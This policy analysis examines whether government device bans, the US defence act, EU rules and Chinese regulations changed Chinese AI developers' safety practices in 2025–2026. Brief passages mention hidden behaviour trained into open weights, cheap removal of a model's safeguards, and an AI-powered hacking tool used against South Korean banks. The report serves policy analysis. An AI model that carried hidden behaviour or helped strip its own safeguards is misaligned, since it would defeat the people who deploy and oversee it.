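### Comparing versions of the same model

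None of these tests compares the versions of a model that its developer serves in China and abroad, though that would be more informative about foreign influence. The closest is CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, in which CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions in different languages and measured how often its answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

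This result shows that one set of weights can behave differently for Chinese and foreign users, though it concerns censorship and doesn't show whether Kimi was safer in one language than another. A developer could therefore publish a single file and give the two groups different refusals by training the model to respond differently in different languages. Moonshot may not have intended the difference, since Chinese text from the internet already reflects Chinese censorship.

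A researcher could test for a difference between markets by sending identical harmful requests, in the same language and on the same day, to a developer's Chinese and international services. If only the international service refused, the developer must be treating its foreign users differently, and foreign rules or customers would be a likely reason. Matching answers would not rule out foreign pressure.

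Researchers could also compare a model's open weights with the developer's own service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Zhipu's API, and warned that API results might differ, especially for safeguards. A stricter API would show that Zhipu had added filters around the model. If Zhipu had added them only for European accounts, European law would be an obvious explanation, but filters on every account could just as well be meant to satisfy Chinese regulators or protect the company's reputation.

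Asking every new model the same set of questions would help show when safety behaviour changed. Suppose the AI Office asked Moonshot about hacking risks but not DeepSeek, and testers put the same questions to both companies' models before and after the request. If only Moonshot's next model improved, the request would be a plausible cause. If both improved by the same amount, a shared cause would be more likely, such as a new Chinese rule or a better training method that both companies had adopted.

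## Government device bans: what they ask for and what followed

A device ban keeps a product off official devices or networks but leaves the public free to use it. More than a dozen national and state governments imposed such bans on DeepSeek in 2025. The bans were orders to the governments' own staff, so DeepSeek did not have to submit or promise anything, unlike in the Italian and South Korean privacy cases. A ban could still improve a developer's safety practice if the developer lost customers because of it and could win them back with better security.

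### The main bans

The US Navy issued one of the earliest bans on 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1. On 28 January the Pentagon blocked DeepSeek on its unclassified network after staff had used the chatbot for about two days.

Christakis and Raj describe most of the bans in the table below. They date Australia's ban to 25 February, but Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) puts it in early February, and the software company Jitterbit gives 4 February. Fortune (2025) had reported the South Korean block by 6 February. The entries for Texas and Taiwan draw on the OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025).

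| Government | Date | Scope | Stated ground | Could DeepSeek remove the ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 24 January 2025 | All use by service members for work | Security and ethical concerns about the model's "origin and usage" | Not its origin |
| US House of Representatives | 30 January 2025 | Official use by staff | Attackers were exploiting DeepSeek to spread malicious software | Partly |
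| NASA | 31 January 2025 | Agency data and networks | Risk of losing data and compromising networks | Partly |
| Taiwan | By 1 February 2025 | Public agencies | Information security | Unclear |
| Texas | By 1 February 2025 | State devices | Data collection; Communist Party infiltration of critical infrastructure | Only the data collection |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Government systems and mobile devices | National security | Unclear |
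| South Korea | By 6 February 2025 | Several ministries, including defence and foreign affairs | Excessive data collection and sharing, according to the intelligence service | Mostly |
| Netherlands | Early February 2025 | Civil servants' work devices | Espionage | No |
| Canada | 7 February 2025 | Mobile devices under the federal IT agency; a recommendation for other departments | Inappropriate collection and retention of personal data | Yes |
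| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | Devices and wireless networks of state bodies and public universities | Weak encryption; code that could send login details to a Chinese state company | Yes |
| Oregon | 12 February 2025 | State devices and networks | Collection of typing patterns; Chinese authorities' access to data | Only the typing patterns |
| Belgium | 2025 | Federal employees' work devices | Precaution, after a cybersecurity assessment | Unclear |
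| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Public administration | Unverifiable handling of data; China's intelligence law | Not the law |
| US Department of Energy | By August 2025 | Department-owned devices, including downloaded weights | "Heightened scrutiny" of AI platforms | Unclear |
| US Congress | 18 December 2025 | Defence Department systems and contractors' defence work | None in the ban itself, which names DeepSeek and its parent | No |

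A government would not have to lift its ban even if its stated reason for the ban no longer applied. Christakis and Raj record no government that had lifted a ban by late January 2026.

A few governments made rules that depended less on where a product came from. On 29 January 2025, India's finance ministry advised officials to avoid all AI tools on office devices, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The British government left the public to decide, but its Department for Work and Pensions allowed some language models on its devices and barred DeepSeek.

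### Faults that DeepSeek could fix

Virginia's order is the most useful to a developer that wants to improve. It cites security researchers who found that DeepSeek's app switched off encryption on certain Apple devices, which left data open to interception. They also found code that could send users' login information to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the United States bars from its telecoms market. DeepSeek could fix both faults in an app update, and outside researchers could check the result.

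Oregon objected that DeepSeek's app collected typing patterns, which can identify a person. DeepSeek told South Korean inspectors that it had never collected this data. If that is true, the company could have answered this objection by correcting a sentence in its privacy policy. Oregon also objected that Chinese authorities could access data stored in China, and rewording the privacy policy would not change that.

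South Korea offers a rough test of whether changing a product can end a device ban. On 9 February 2025, its intelligence service said that DeepSeek used all user input to train its model, shared data with advertisers without limit, and could send chat records to servers owned by other Chinese companies. By the end of April, DeepSeek had made most of the changes the privacy regulator wanted, and its app was back in the app stores. Christakis and Raj report the app's return but don't report that any ministry lifted its block. If the ministries kept their blocks, the changes restored DeepSeek's access to the general public but not to government users.

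### Grounds that it could not

The Czech cybersecurity agency cited China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. DeepSeek cannot change that law or promise to disobey it. It could store foreign users' data outside China, which would make covert access harder, but Chinese officials could still order its staff in Hangzhou to hand the data over. At most, it could hold less data, or none, since it can't hand over conversations it has already deleted.

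The Dutch ban appears to depend even more on nationality. *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount*, a post by the technology company Introl, reports that the Netherlands applied a policy on apps from "countries with an offensive cyber program". Under such a policy, an app from one of those countries would fail even if its encryption were perfect.

Some American states also drew up lists of banned Chinese products. Nebraska barred applications owned by affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party. Tennessee and Alabama banned the AI agent Manus as well as DeepSeek, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*, and Arkansas and Georgia added the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8. These products have little in common except their Chinese origins. US Commerce Department bureaus told staff to avoid DeepSeek, described in one email as "the new Chinese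 based AI", according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

Governments that worry about Chinese law have some reason to ignore a company's improvements. An agency that handles secrets can't easily verify what a foreign company does with its data, and the company may have no legal way to refuse its own government. A ban based on origin is also easy to apply, since officials need only find out who made the app. Such a ban may be a sensible security measure for a ministry, but it gives the excluded company no standard to meet.

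A government can also avoid the data problem as companies do, by running the model on other servers. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India could host DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers after security checks.

### The ban on downloaded weights

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear arsenal and national laboratories, has banned DeepSeek's products from all devices it owns. The ban includes "downloadable 'open weights' AI models", according to a University of Idaho notice of 7 August 2025 that applies the department's requirements to the university's research. Scientists therefore cannot use DeepSeek on those devices, even offline.

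A model running on a disconnected American computer stores nothing in China, so storage there can't explain this rule. Christakis and Raj suggest that the model itself could contain vulnerabilities, or that its licence terms could compromise federally funded research. DeepSeek has largely dealt with the licensing problem by using the permissive MIT licence. Concerns about vulnerabilities would be harder to address, because a developer can train hidden behaviour into weights that pass an ordinary malware scan. DeepSeek could reduce suspicion by disclosing more about its training and inviting outside tests, but clean results would not prove that the weights were safe.

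A ban on weights also affects different companies from a ban on the app. DeepSeek loses a user if a laboratory stops using its app, but it loses no income if the laboratory stops running downloaded weights or renting them from a host, because its licence lets others use the model for free.

### The American defence act

In December 2025, Congress went further than most governments by extending a ban from officials to the companies that work for them. The president signed the annual defence act on 18 December (Berger, Vera and Johnson, 2026). Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems. Contractors may not use it on defence contracts either. The act also bars intelligence agencies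 from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press.

The definition covers AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, its parent company. It also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%, directly or indirectly. The ban includes any "successor" AI, so DeepSeek can't avoid the ban by releasing a safer model.

For other Chinese developers, the Secretary must consider guidance to remove their AI if it poses a national security risk, but does not have to issue any. If the Secretary does issue guidance about a model, contractors can't use that model for defence work either. Summaries of the law sometimes miss this difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a prohibition that covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North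 Korea generally. Under the statute, a contractor could still use Qwen or Kimi for defence work unless the Secretary had issued guidance against it.

This could give Alibaba or Moonshot a small incentive to improve, which DeepSeek does not have. The Secretary has to decide whether their AI is a risk, and good test results or better security might influence that decision. But being based in China is enough to bring a company within the Secretary's power, and the law does not say what evidence would reassure the Secretary.

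To meet the government's needs, the Secretary can waive the ban on a model case by case for research, testing, intelligence and military operations, or "mission critical functions", but must then take whatever steps seem necessary to limit the risks. Nothing in the section lets DeepSeek apply for approval after fixing a fault.

American developers face different incentives under the same act. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) explains that Congress told the department to write guidelines for evaluating AI models' performance, documentation and security, and also ordered a security framework to address poisoned training data, tampering and theft. The law firm expects companies that prepare for these rules to have an advantage in selling to the military. An American developer that documents its models well could win defence contracts that DeepSeek can't get, however good its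 models are.

Contractors may drop DeepSeek more widely than the law requires. A company that makes both aircraft parts and kitchen equipment could legally keep DeepSeek for the kitchen business. But Freshfields expects contractors and their suppliers to have to certify that they comply, and a false certificate can lead to a fraud case. Banning the model company-wide may be cheaper than making sure no engineer uses it on the wrong project.

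### Whether bans reward better security

Supporters of device bans can argue that they increase the penalty for poor security because private companies copy them. After Australia's ban, the telecoms companies Telstra, Optus and TPG barred DeepSeek from work devices. In Japan, Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank stopped employees from using it after the government restricted its use in ministries. Samsung and LG restricted it in South Korea. Large companies pay for software, so losing them should matter much more to a developer than losing a few thousand civil servants who use a free app.

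Companies can also learn things from a ban that they would struggle to find out for themselves. For instance, Virginia's order repeated the findings about encryption and login data, so an information-security manager at a small company could act on them without inspecting the app. Other developers could read the same order and fix similar faults before their own apps were banned.

The opposing argument is that a ban based on nationality removes the reward for improving. Suppose better encryption and an outside audit would cost a developer $2 million a year, and government customers would bring in $10 million. If the work gave the developer a 40% chance of getting a ban lifted, its expected gain would be $4 million, enough to justify the cost. If the government will never buy from a Chinese company, the chance is zero and the developer needs another reason to spend the $2 million.

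Private customers could give DeepSeek a reason to improve, depending on why they stopped using the product. If they would take DeepSeek back after a clean audit, the spread of bans to private companies gives it a strong reason to improve. If they were following their government and would wait for it to change its mind, the spread makes the penalty larger, but DeepSeek still can't do anything about it. Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries cited data security, but neither is reported to have set a condition for the app's return.

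DeepSeek's conduct so far offers little evidence for the supporters' view. Christakis and Raj examine in detail how it responded to privacy regulators, but they describe no change it made in response to a device ban. DeepSeek made security repairs in South Korea while several ministries were blocking it, so the blocks may have added to the pressure. But a more obvious reason for the repairs is that the privacy regulator had given DeepSeek a list of faults and could let the app back into the stores.

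A company that bans the DeepSeek app can rent the same model from an American host, which puts no pressure on DeepSeek to improve the model.

### DeepSeek's growth in other markets

Critics also argue that the bans send Chinese developers to countries that require less of them. The usual evidence is a set of estimates, cited by Christakis and Raj, that Microsoft's AI Economy Institute published in January 2026. In those estimates, DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe, where most of the bans were, and high in several countries without bans.

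| Country | DeepSeek's estimated market share | Another likely reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | Home market |
| Belarus | 56% | Limited access to American services |
| Cuba | 49% | Limited access to American services |
| Russia | 43% | Limited access to American services |
| Iran | 25% | Limited access to American services |
| Syria | 23% | Limited access to American services |
| Ethiopia | 18% | Free to use |
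| Zimbabwe | 17% | Free to use |

The estimates fit the argument that DeepSeek can grow without government customers in rich countries. But its share without the bans is unknown, because the bans began within days of R1's release, before the chatbot had a stable share in any Western country. DeepSeek might have stayed small in Canada anyway, since Canadians could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its position in Russia is probably due more to the absence of those services there than to Canadian government policy.

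Distribution also affects whether people use DeepSeek. Microsoft found that some Chinese smartphones, including Huawei's, came with it installed or built into the system. A customer in Ethiopia who buys such a phone may use DeepSeek because it is already there, regardless of Australia's government device ban.

Device bans also cover too few people to have much direct effect on DeepSeek's share of a national market. Suppose 4% of a country's chatbot users prefer DeepSeek and one user in 20 works for the government. If government workers like DeepSeek as much as everyone else does, and all of them stop using it, its share falls from 4% to 3.8%. In practice, some would keep using it at home, so the drop would be smaller. A ban could have a much larger effect by scaring private employers or the general public away from DeepSeek, but news reports about DeepSeek's privacy policy could have had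 the same effect.

The other common figure, reported in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, is a 960% rise in downloads of DeepSeek's models from the Hugging Face website in the nine months after R1's release.

Those downloads are copies of model weights, so they are a poor measure of app use. A cloud host might download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a researcher's software might download the same file every time it starts. Most of the bans covered the app or its use by officials, so a programmer in Sydney could download the weights throughout without breaking any rule. The download figure shows that the bans didn't prevent strong interest in the weights, but not whether interest would have grown faster or slower without the bans.

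Other Chinese developers also grew over the same period. Christakis and Raj cite a Stanford analysis that found Chinese developers had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. By September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on the site were adapted from Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded model family that month, although few governments had banned it by name. Cheap, capable open models seem to explain DeepSeek's growth better than a search for customers to replace those it lost to bans.

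The Czech ban would allow a better test because it came five months after most of the others. A researcher could compare monthly DeepSeek use in the Czech Republic and in a similar country without a ban, before and after July 2025. If use fell only among Czechs, the ban would be a plausible cause. To learn whether the ban improved the app's security, the researcher would also have to check successive versions of the app to see whether DeepSeek fixed the faults officials had named sooner than comparable faults no government had mentioned.

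### What American companies did

The bans on official devices did not stop American businesses from adopting Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of three adopters: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry began in April.

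Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each of which had cost it at least $5,000 in computing and other operating expenses. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything.

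A ban gives a government little leverage over a developer whose customers get the product for free. If Washington had forced Airbnb to drop Qwen, for example, Alibaba would have lost a well-known user and perhaps some influence, but no income from Airbnb.

The companies ran the models on servers in the United States, which also weakened the usual argument for a ban. The committees accepted that hosting them there substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. They were still concerned about dependence, hidden behaviour and the developers' ties to the Chinese state. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system.

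The chairmen compared this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. A House committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The House Committee on Homeland Security argues that AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

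The same report contains evidence that developers could soon have more to lose from a ban. It finds that Chinese companies have begun to earn money from models they first gave away, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A ban on such a model would cost its developer licence fees. But the committee also says state investment funds and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. A company with that support may care less about losing American customers than one would expect from its accounts.

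The report also describes a danger that device bans do little to prevent. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own networks more than a year earlier, but those blocks could not stop a criminal from using a model that anyone can download. The committee adds that someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

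### Federal bills and proposals

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Others would support American open-weight models and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's AI components, so buyers could check whether it contained a Chinese model.

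The proposed bar would extend the defence act's approach to other federal contracts and to more developers. It would probably greatly change which models contractors buy. But if it applied to every Chinese model regardless of test results, Moonshot would gain nothing under it by testing more carefully than DeepSeek. The chairmen also recommended systematic evaluation of Chinese models. That could do more for safety practice, because published results would let a developer see its faults and let buyers outside the US government reward it for fixing them.

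Congress has considered similar limits since DeepSeek's rise. In February 2025, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Darin LaHood, both members of the House Intelligence Committee, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It would require every federal agency to remove DeepSeek under standards written by the White House budget office. The bill had not passed when Christakis and Raj wrote in late January 2026, but the defence act had already imposed a narrower ban on the military.

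In April 2025 the House China committee suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying any Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. The chairmen were still asking for a bar on federal contract work 19 months later, so Congress had evidently not adopted a general ban. Meanwhile, a bill that advanced in September 2026 would try persuasion, by promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the warnings described specific faults, a Chinese developer could fix them and tell its customers. The defence act gives DeepSeek no reason to do this.

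## Timing evidence: whether Chinese rules explain the same changes

Chinese developers are also regulated by the Chinese government, which can order a chatbot offline in China and, as Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), could stop any Chinese company from publishing its model weights. If a Chinese rule required a practice before any foreign government asked for it, access to foreign markets is a poor explanation for that practice. By this test, Chinese rules explain the labels on AI-generated content and probably many refusals, while foreign rules explain the European paperwork and the Korean privacy changes. The precautions against hacking are consistent with both explanations.

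Mandarin generally has one word for safety and security, as Webster notes, so a Chinese "safety" rule may be about censorship or protecting networks.

### What the Chinese rules cover

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. A company whose service could sway public opinion must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

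Official guidance from February 2024 sets out the test. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, terrorism, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse. It can refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer, which keeps a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive.

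A developer preparing for this test would train its model to refuse plainly worded requests, and would have less reason to protect it against elaborate attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved much like a model trained this way when FAR.AI tested it. The Chinese test therefore explains its refusals at least as well as foreign demand does. But most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination and people's rights, so a developer could pass without finding out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

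The guidance also calls for a setting, no more than four clicks from the main screen, that lets users keep their conversations out of training. When DeepSeek gave South Korean users a training opt-out in March 2025, it may therefore have been extending a feature it already had in China. But Chinese rules don't explain why South Koreans got the opt-out that month and Europeans did not, because the guidance covers only services in China.

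| Chinese measure | Date | Areas of safety practice | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and content tests | August 2023; guidance in February 2024 | Data protection, model behaviour, and documentation that goes to regulators | Registration is binding for many public services in China |
| Labelling rules | 1 September 2025 | Consumer warnings | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | All four, including severe risks | Voluntary |
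| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | Data protection; general support for monitoring AI risks | Binding, but sets no test for models |
| AI ethics review measures | 2 April 2026 | Review of projects, which could include severe risks | Institutions must set up committees |
| Draft export controls | 16 October 2026 | Severe risks, mainly hacking | Draft, but exporters must already register |

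The governance framework comes closest to the severe-risk duties in the EU AI Act. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, highlighted the framework's guidance on classifying risks and countering them throughout an AI system's life. However, the framework is not legally binding. It also came out 13 months before Moonshot announced its precautions against hacking, so the timing is weak evidence that the framework prompted them.

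The amended Cybersecurity Law raises fines and adds its first article on AI. That article commits the state to supporting research and computing, and calls for better ethics rules and risk monitoring. It does not specify what a developer must test or when to hold back a model.

The ethics measures could have more effect on how developers work. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that ten government bodies issued them jointly, and that companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees to review AI projects in advance. These committees could ask about biological weapons, but they could also spend their time on bias and consent. Concordia AI also expects Chinese standards on the security of AI agents.

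### Labelling as a test case

China and the EU both require companies to mark AI-generated content, but their rules differ slightly and start on different dates. Under the Chinese rules, services must add a label people can see or hear, such as a line of text beside a chatbot's answer. They must also put a hidden label in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with an image or video. On 1 September 2025, the day these rules took effect, DeepSeek announced that it was labelling AI-generated content and published an explanation of how it trained its models.

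Chinese law is the best explanation for DeepSeek's September 2025 labels, because the EU's duties began eleven months later. If a developer had put the same labels on its international service that month, a Chinese rule would have spread abroad through its products, the reverse of the Brussels Effect.

The type of mark a developer uses can be better evidence of which rules influenced it than the date the mark appeared. The Chinese standard specifies a metadata field named "AIGC", which identifies the company that made the content and gives the item a number. Metadata is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot. Chinese rules encourage companies to add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the image itself, but do not require one. The EU AI Act requires marks to be robust as far as technically feasible, which gives a developer a stronger reason to use a watermark.

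Suppose ByteDance's image generator had used only metadata since September 2025 and added a watermark for European users in July 2026. Chinese law would explain the metadata, and EU law would probably explain the watermark. A researcher could check this by comparing images saved from the international service before and after the change. If the watermark appeared in China on the same day, EU law could still be the cause, since ByteDance might find a single system cheaper.

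The Chinese deadline also fell close to DeepSeek's promises to Italy's competition authority. DeepSeek had just labelled its AI-generated content for China, so it could promise Italy a similar notice eleven days later with little extra work. But the Chinese rules did not require a warning in Italian, and the authority had opened its case months earlier.

### Promises about severe risks

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up internal structures to keep advanced systems secure. The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated the signing.

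Carnegie found that the Chinese commitments strongly resemble the Seoul Commitments, which Zhipu and other AI companies from several countries had made at a summit that May. Foreign ideas evidently influenced the Chinese text. But the resemblance is weak evidence that foreign markets did, because a company could ignore either set of commitments without losing customers.

The dates also suggest that foreign regulators were not the cause. DeepSeek signed the commitments in December 2024, before it released R1 and before Italy or South Korea had contacted it. The companies renewed and slightly expanded the commitments in July 2025, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. By then, DeepSeek had spent six months dealing with foreign privacy regulators. If that experience had made it more careful about safety generally, it would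 have had reason to sign again.

AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU and signed the whole Code of Practice. If European rules had not yet produced good safety practice at a European company, they were unlikely to have done so at DeepSeek. The European Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, so later grades will be a fairer test.

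The most detailed Chinese work on severe risks has come from outside the seven developers. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, which has state backing, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing these risks, along with test results. The framework covers risks including biological and chemical misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The lab found that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line.

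Concordia AI now runs a public platform that monitors such risks. According to the listing of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, it launched a second version on 19 July 2026 and reported the following month that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Outside monitoring gives developers information about their models, but they still have to decide whether to act on it.

Chinese interest in these risks predates most of the foreign demands. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, including research on misuse in biology and chemistry. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A developer could have learned from its own researchers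 that these risks mattered, without pressure from the EU or an order from the Chinese government.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies also signed narrower commitments on the safety of AI agents. The same industry alliance led that effort and has also run security tests and collected good practices from cloud providers.

### The dates compared

The table sets the main changes beside the nearest Chinese and foreign demands. "Both" means that the timing does not rule out either one.

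| Date | Change | Chinese demand | Foreign demand | Which one fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2025 | DeepSeek adds a training opt-out in South Korea | 2024 guidance, for services in China | Korean privacy inquiry | Foreign |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek names a GDPR representative | None | Greek order a week earlier | Foreign |
| 1 September 2025 | DeepSeek announces labels for AI-generated content | Labelling rules, the same day | EU duty eleven months later | Chinese |
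| 12 September 2025 | DeepSeek offers warnings in Italian | Labelling rules, for services in China | Italian consumer case | Foreign |
| 22 July 2026 | MiniMax completes its training-content summary | No equivalent public form | EU enforcement eleven days later | Foreign |
| 14 August 2026 | Zhipu releases GLM-5.3 with limits on hacking features | Talks with officials, reported on 8 July | US test results, published on 8 July | Both |
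| By 22 October 2026 | DeepSeek and MiniMax register technology exports | Registration rule of 16 October | None | Chinese |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot announces that it removed hacking material | Draft export controls of 16 October | US and British tests in July; EU enforcement | Both |
| 4 and 16 November 2026 | Tencent and Alibaba announce limits on hacking data | Draft export controls | EU enforcement | Both |

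Every change that fits only the foreign or only the Chinese explanation concerns data protection, labels, warnings or paperwork. Rules in those areas usually specify an action and a date, so a match is easy to see. The severe-risk changes all fit both explanations.

The effects of foreign and Chinese pressure are especially hard to separate in Zhipu's case. On 8 July, the day CAISI criticised GLM-5.2, The Straits Times carried a report that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. Zhipu may have introduced GLM-5.3's safeguards to respond to the American testers, to reassure Chinese officials, or for neither reason.

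### Does the content match?

The content of the hacking precautions is slightly better evidence than their dates. According to Xinhua, the draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but let companies export tools for finding software flaws if they have a licence. Alibaba drew a similar line between attack and defence in Qwen4-Max's training data. The EU AI Act has no such rule about training data, so this part of Alibaba's work resembles the Chinese draft more closely.

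However, security researchers have long distinguished between defence and attack, so Alibaba could have made that distinction without reading the export draft. The draft's hacking provisions also don't explain Qwen4-Max's safety training on weapons risks, but the EU's Code of Practice and China's voluntary framework both cover those risks.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max only 31 days after the export proposal, so if officials influenced its training data, they probably did so earlier. They could have done so around the time of the reported talks in July, about four months before the launch. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro three and a half months after those talks were reported, but the report does not name it as a participant.

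Foreign governments may also influence Chinese developers through Beijing. AsiaOne reported that China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, along with a channel for reporting incidents to each other. If American officials used those talks to ask for limits on hacking, and Chinese officials passed the request on, a foreign government would have changed a developer's practice without offering market access or threatening to withdraw it. Chinese officials also have their own concerns about AI-powered cyberattacks, and AsiaOne names Anthropic's Mythos as one of the models whose abilities alarmed them.

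### Export controls and open weights

Beijing's rules can also make it harder for a developer to satisfy foreign governments. Companies have had to register exports of the technologies listed in the October proposal since the day it came out, although the rules are not yet final. China's commerce ministry requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control (商务部, 2026).

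The main items the ministry lists for the form are the two parties, the destination, the technology, its use and its expected price. These do not include safety test results, so a developer can complete the Chinese paperwork, like the European paperwork, without changing its model.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft also has thresholds for large models, citing Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The thresholds are more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities in the world's top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as the model it extends, so it would exceed the size threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and would not, though it could still be covered because of its training compute or abilities.

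The EU's systemic-risk threshold is a tenth of China's compute threshold. Developers must test models above the EU threshold, whereas a model above the Chinese threshold may need permission to leave the country, even if its developer has tested it well.

So far the controls look less restrictive than this suggests. The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, and technology already public falls outside the controls. The account that Stan cites reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models and license them abroad, though neither company had confirmed this. If the report is right, DeepSeek met a Chinese requirement in six days at most. It appointed a European representative about as fast after Greece ordered it to, and both authorities had asked for one specific, inexpensive step.

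The draft controls exclude API access, so the AI Office could test a closed Chinese model through its API without causing the developer any export problem. If the Office wanted the weights on its own machines, the developer might need a Chinese licence first.

The exclusion of API access also gives developers a reason to keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max a month after the proposal. But Alibaba has a commercial motive too, since it can charge for a model that nobody else can host. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. He notes that officials allowed the open-weight release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might lead them to change course.

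### Data that must stay in China

Chinese law also limits what a developer can give a foreign regulator. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is debatable whether the EU's AI Office is such a body, but a cautious developer might ask the Chinese government for approval before answering it. A late answer would then not necessarily mean the developer was unwilling to comply.

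A recent case outside AI gives companies more reason for caution. On 19 August 2026, China's justice ministry found that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction abroad when it investigated the retailer JD.com under its rules on foreign subsidies, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026). Five days later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about AI models. The JD.com finding does not apply to those requests, but it shows Beijing is willing to contest EU investigations that reach into China.

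In September the CAC began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have gone to Anthropic. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of relaying their customers' requests to Claude to collect its answers. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 23 million exchanges for Moonshot, and more than 12.1 million for DeepSeek within 14 days. The CAC summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. It had not decided on any penalty by 22 September.

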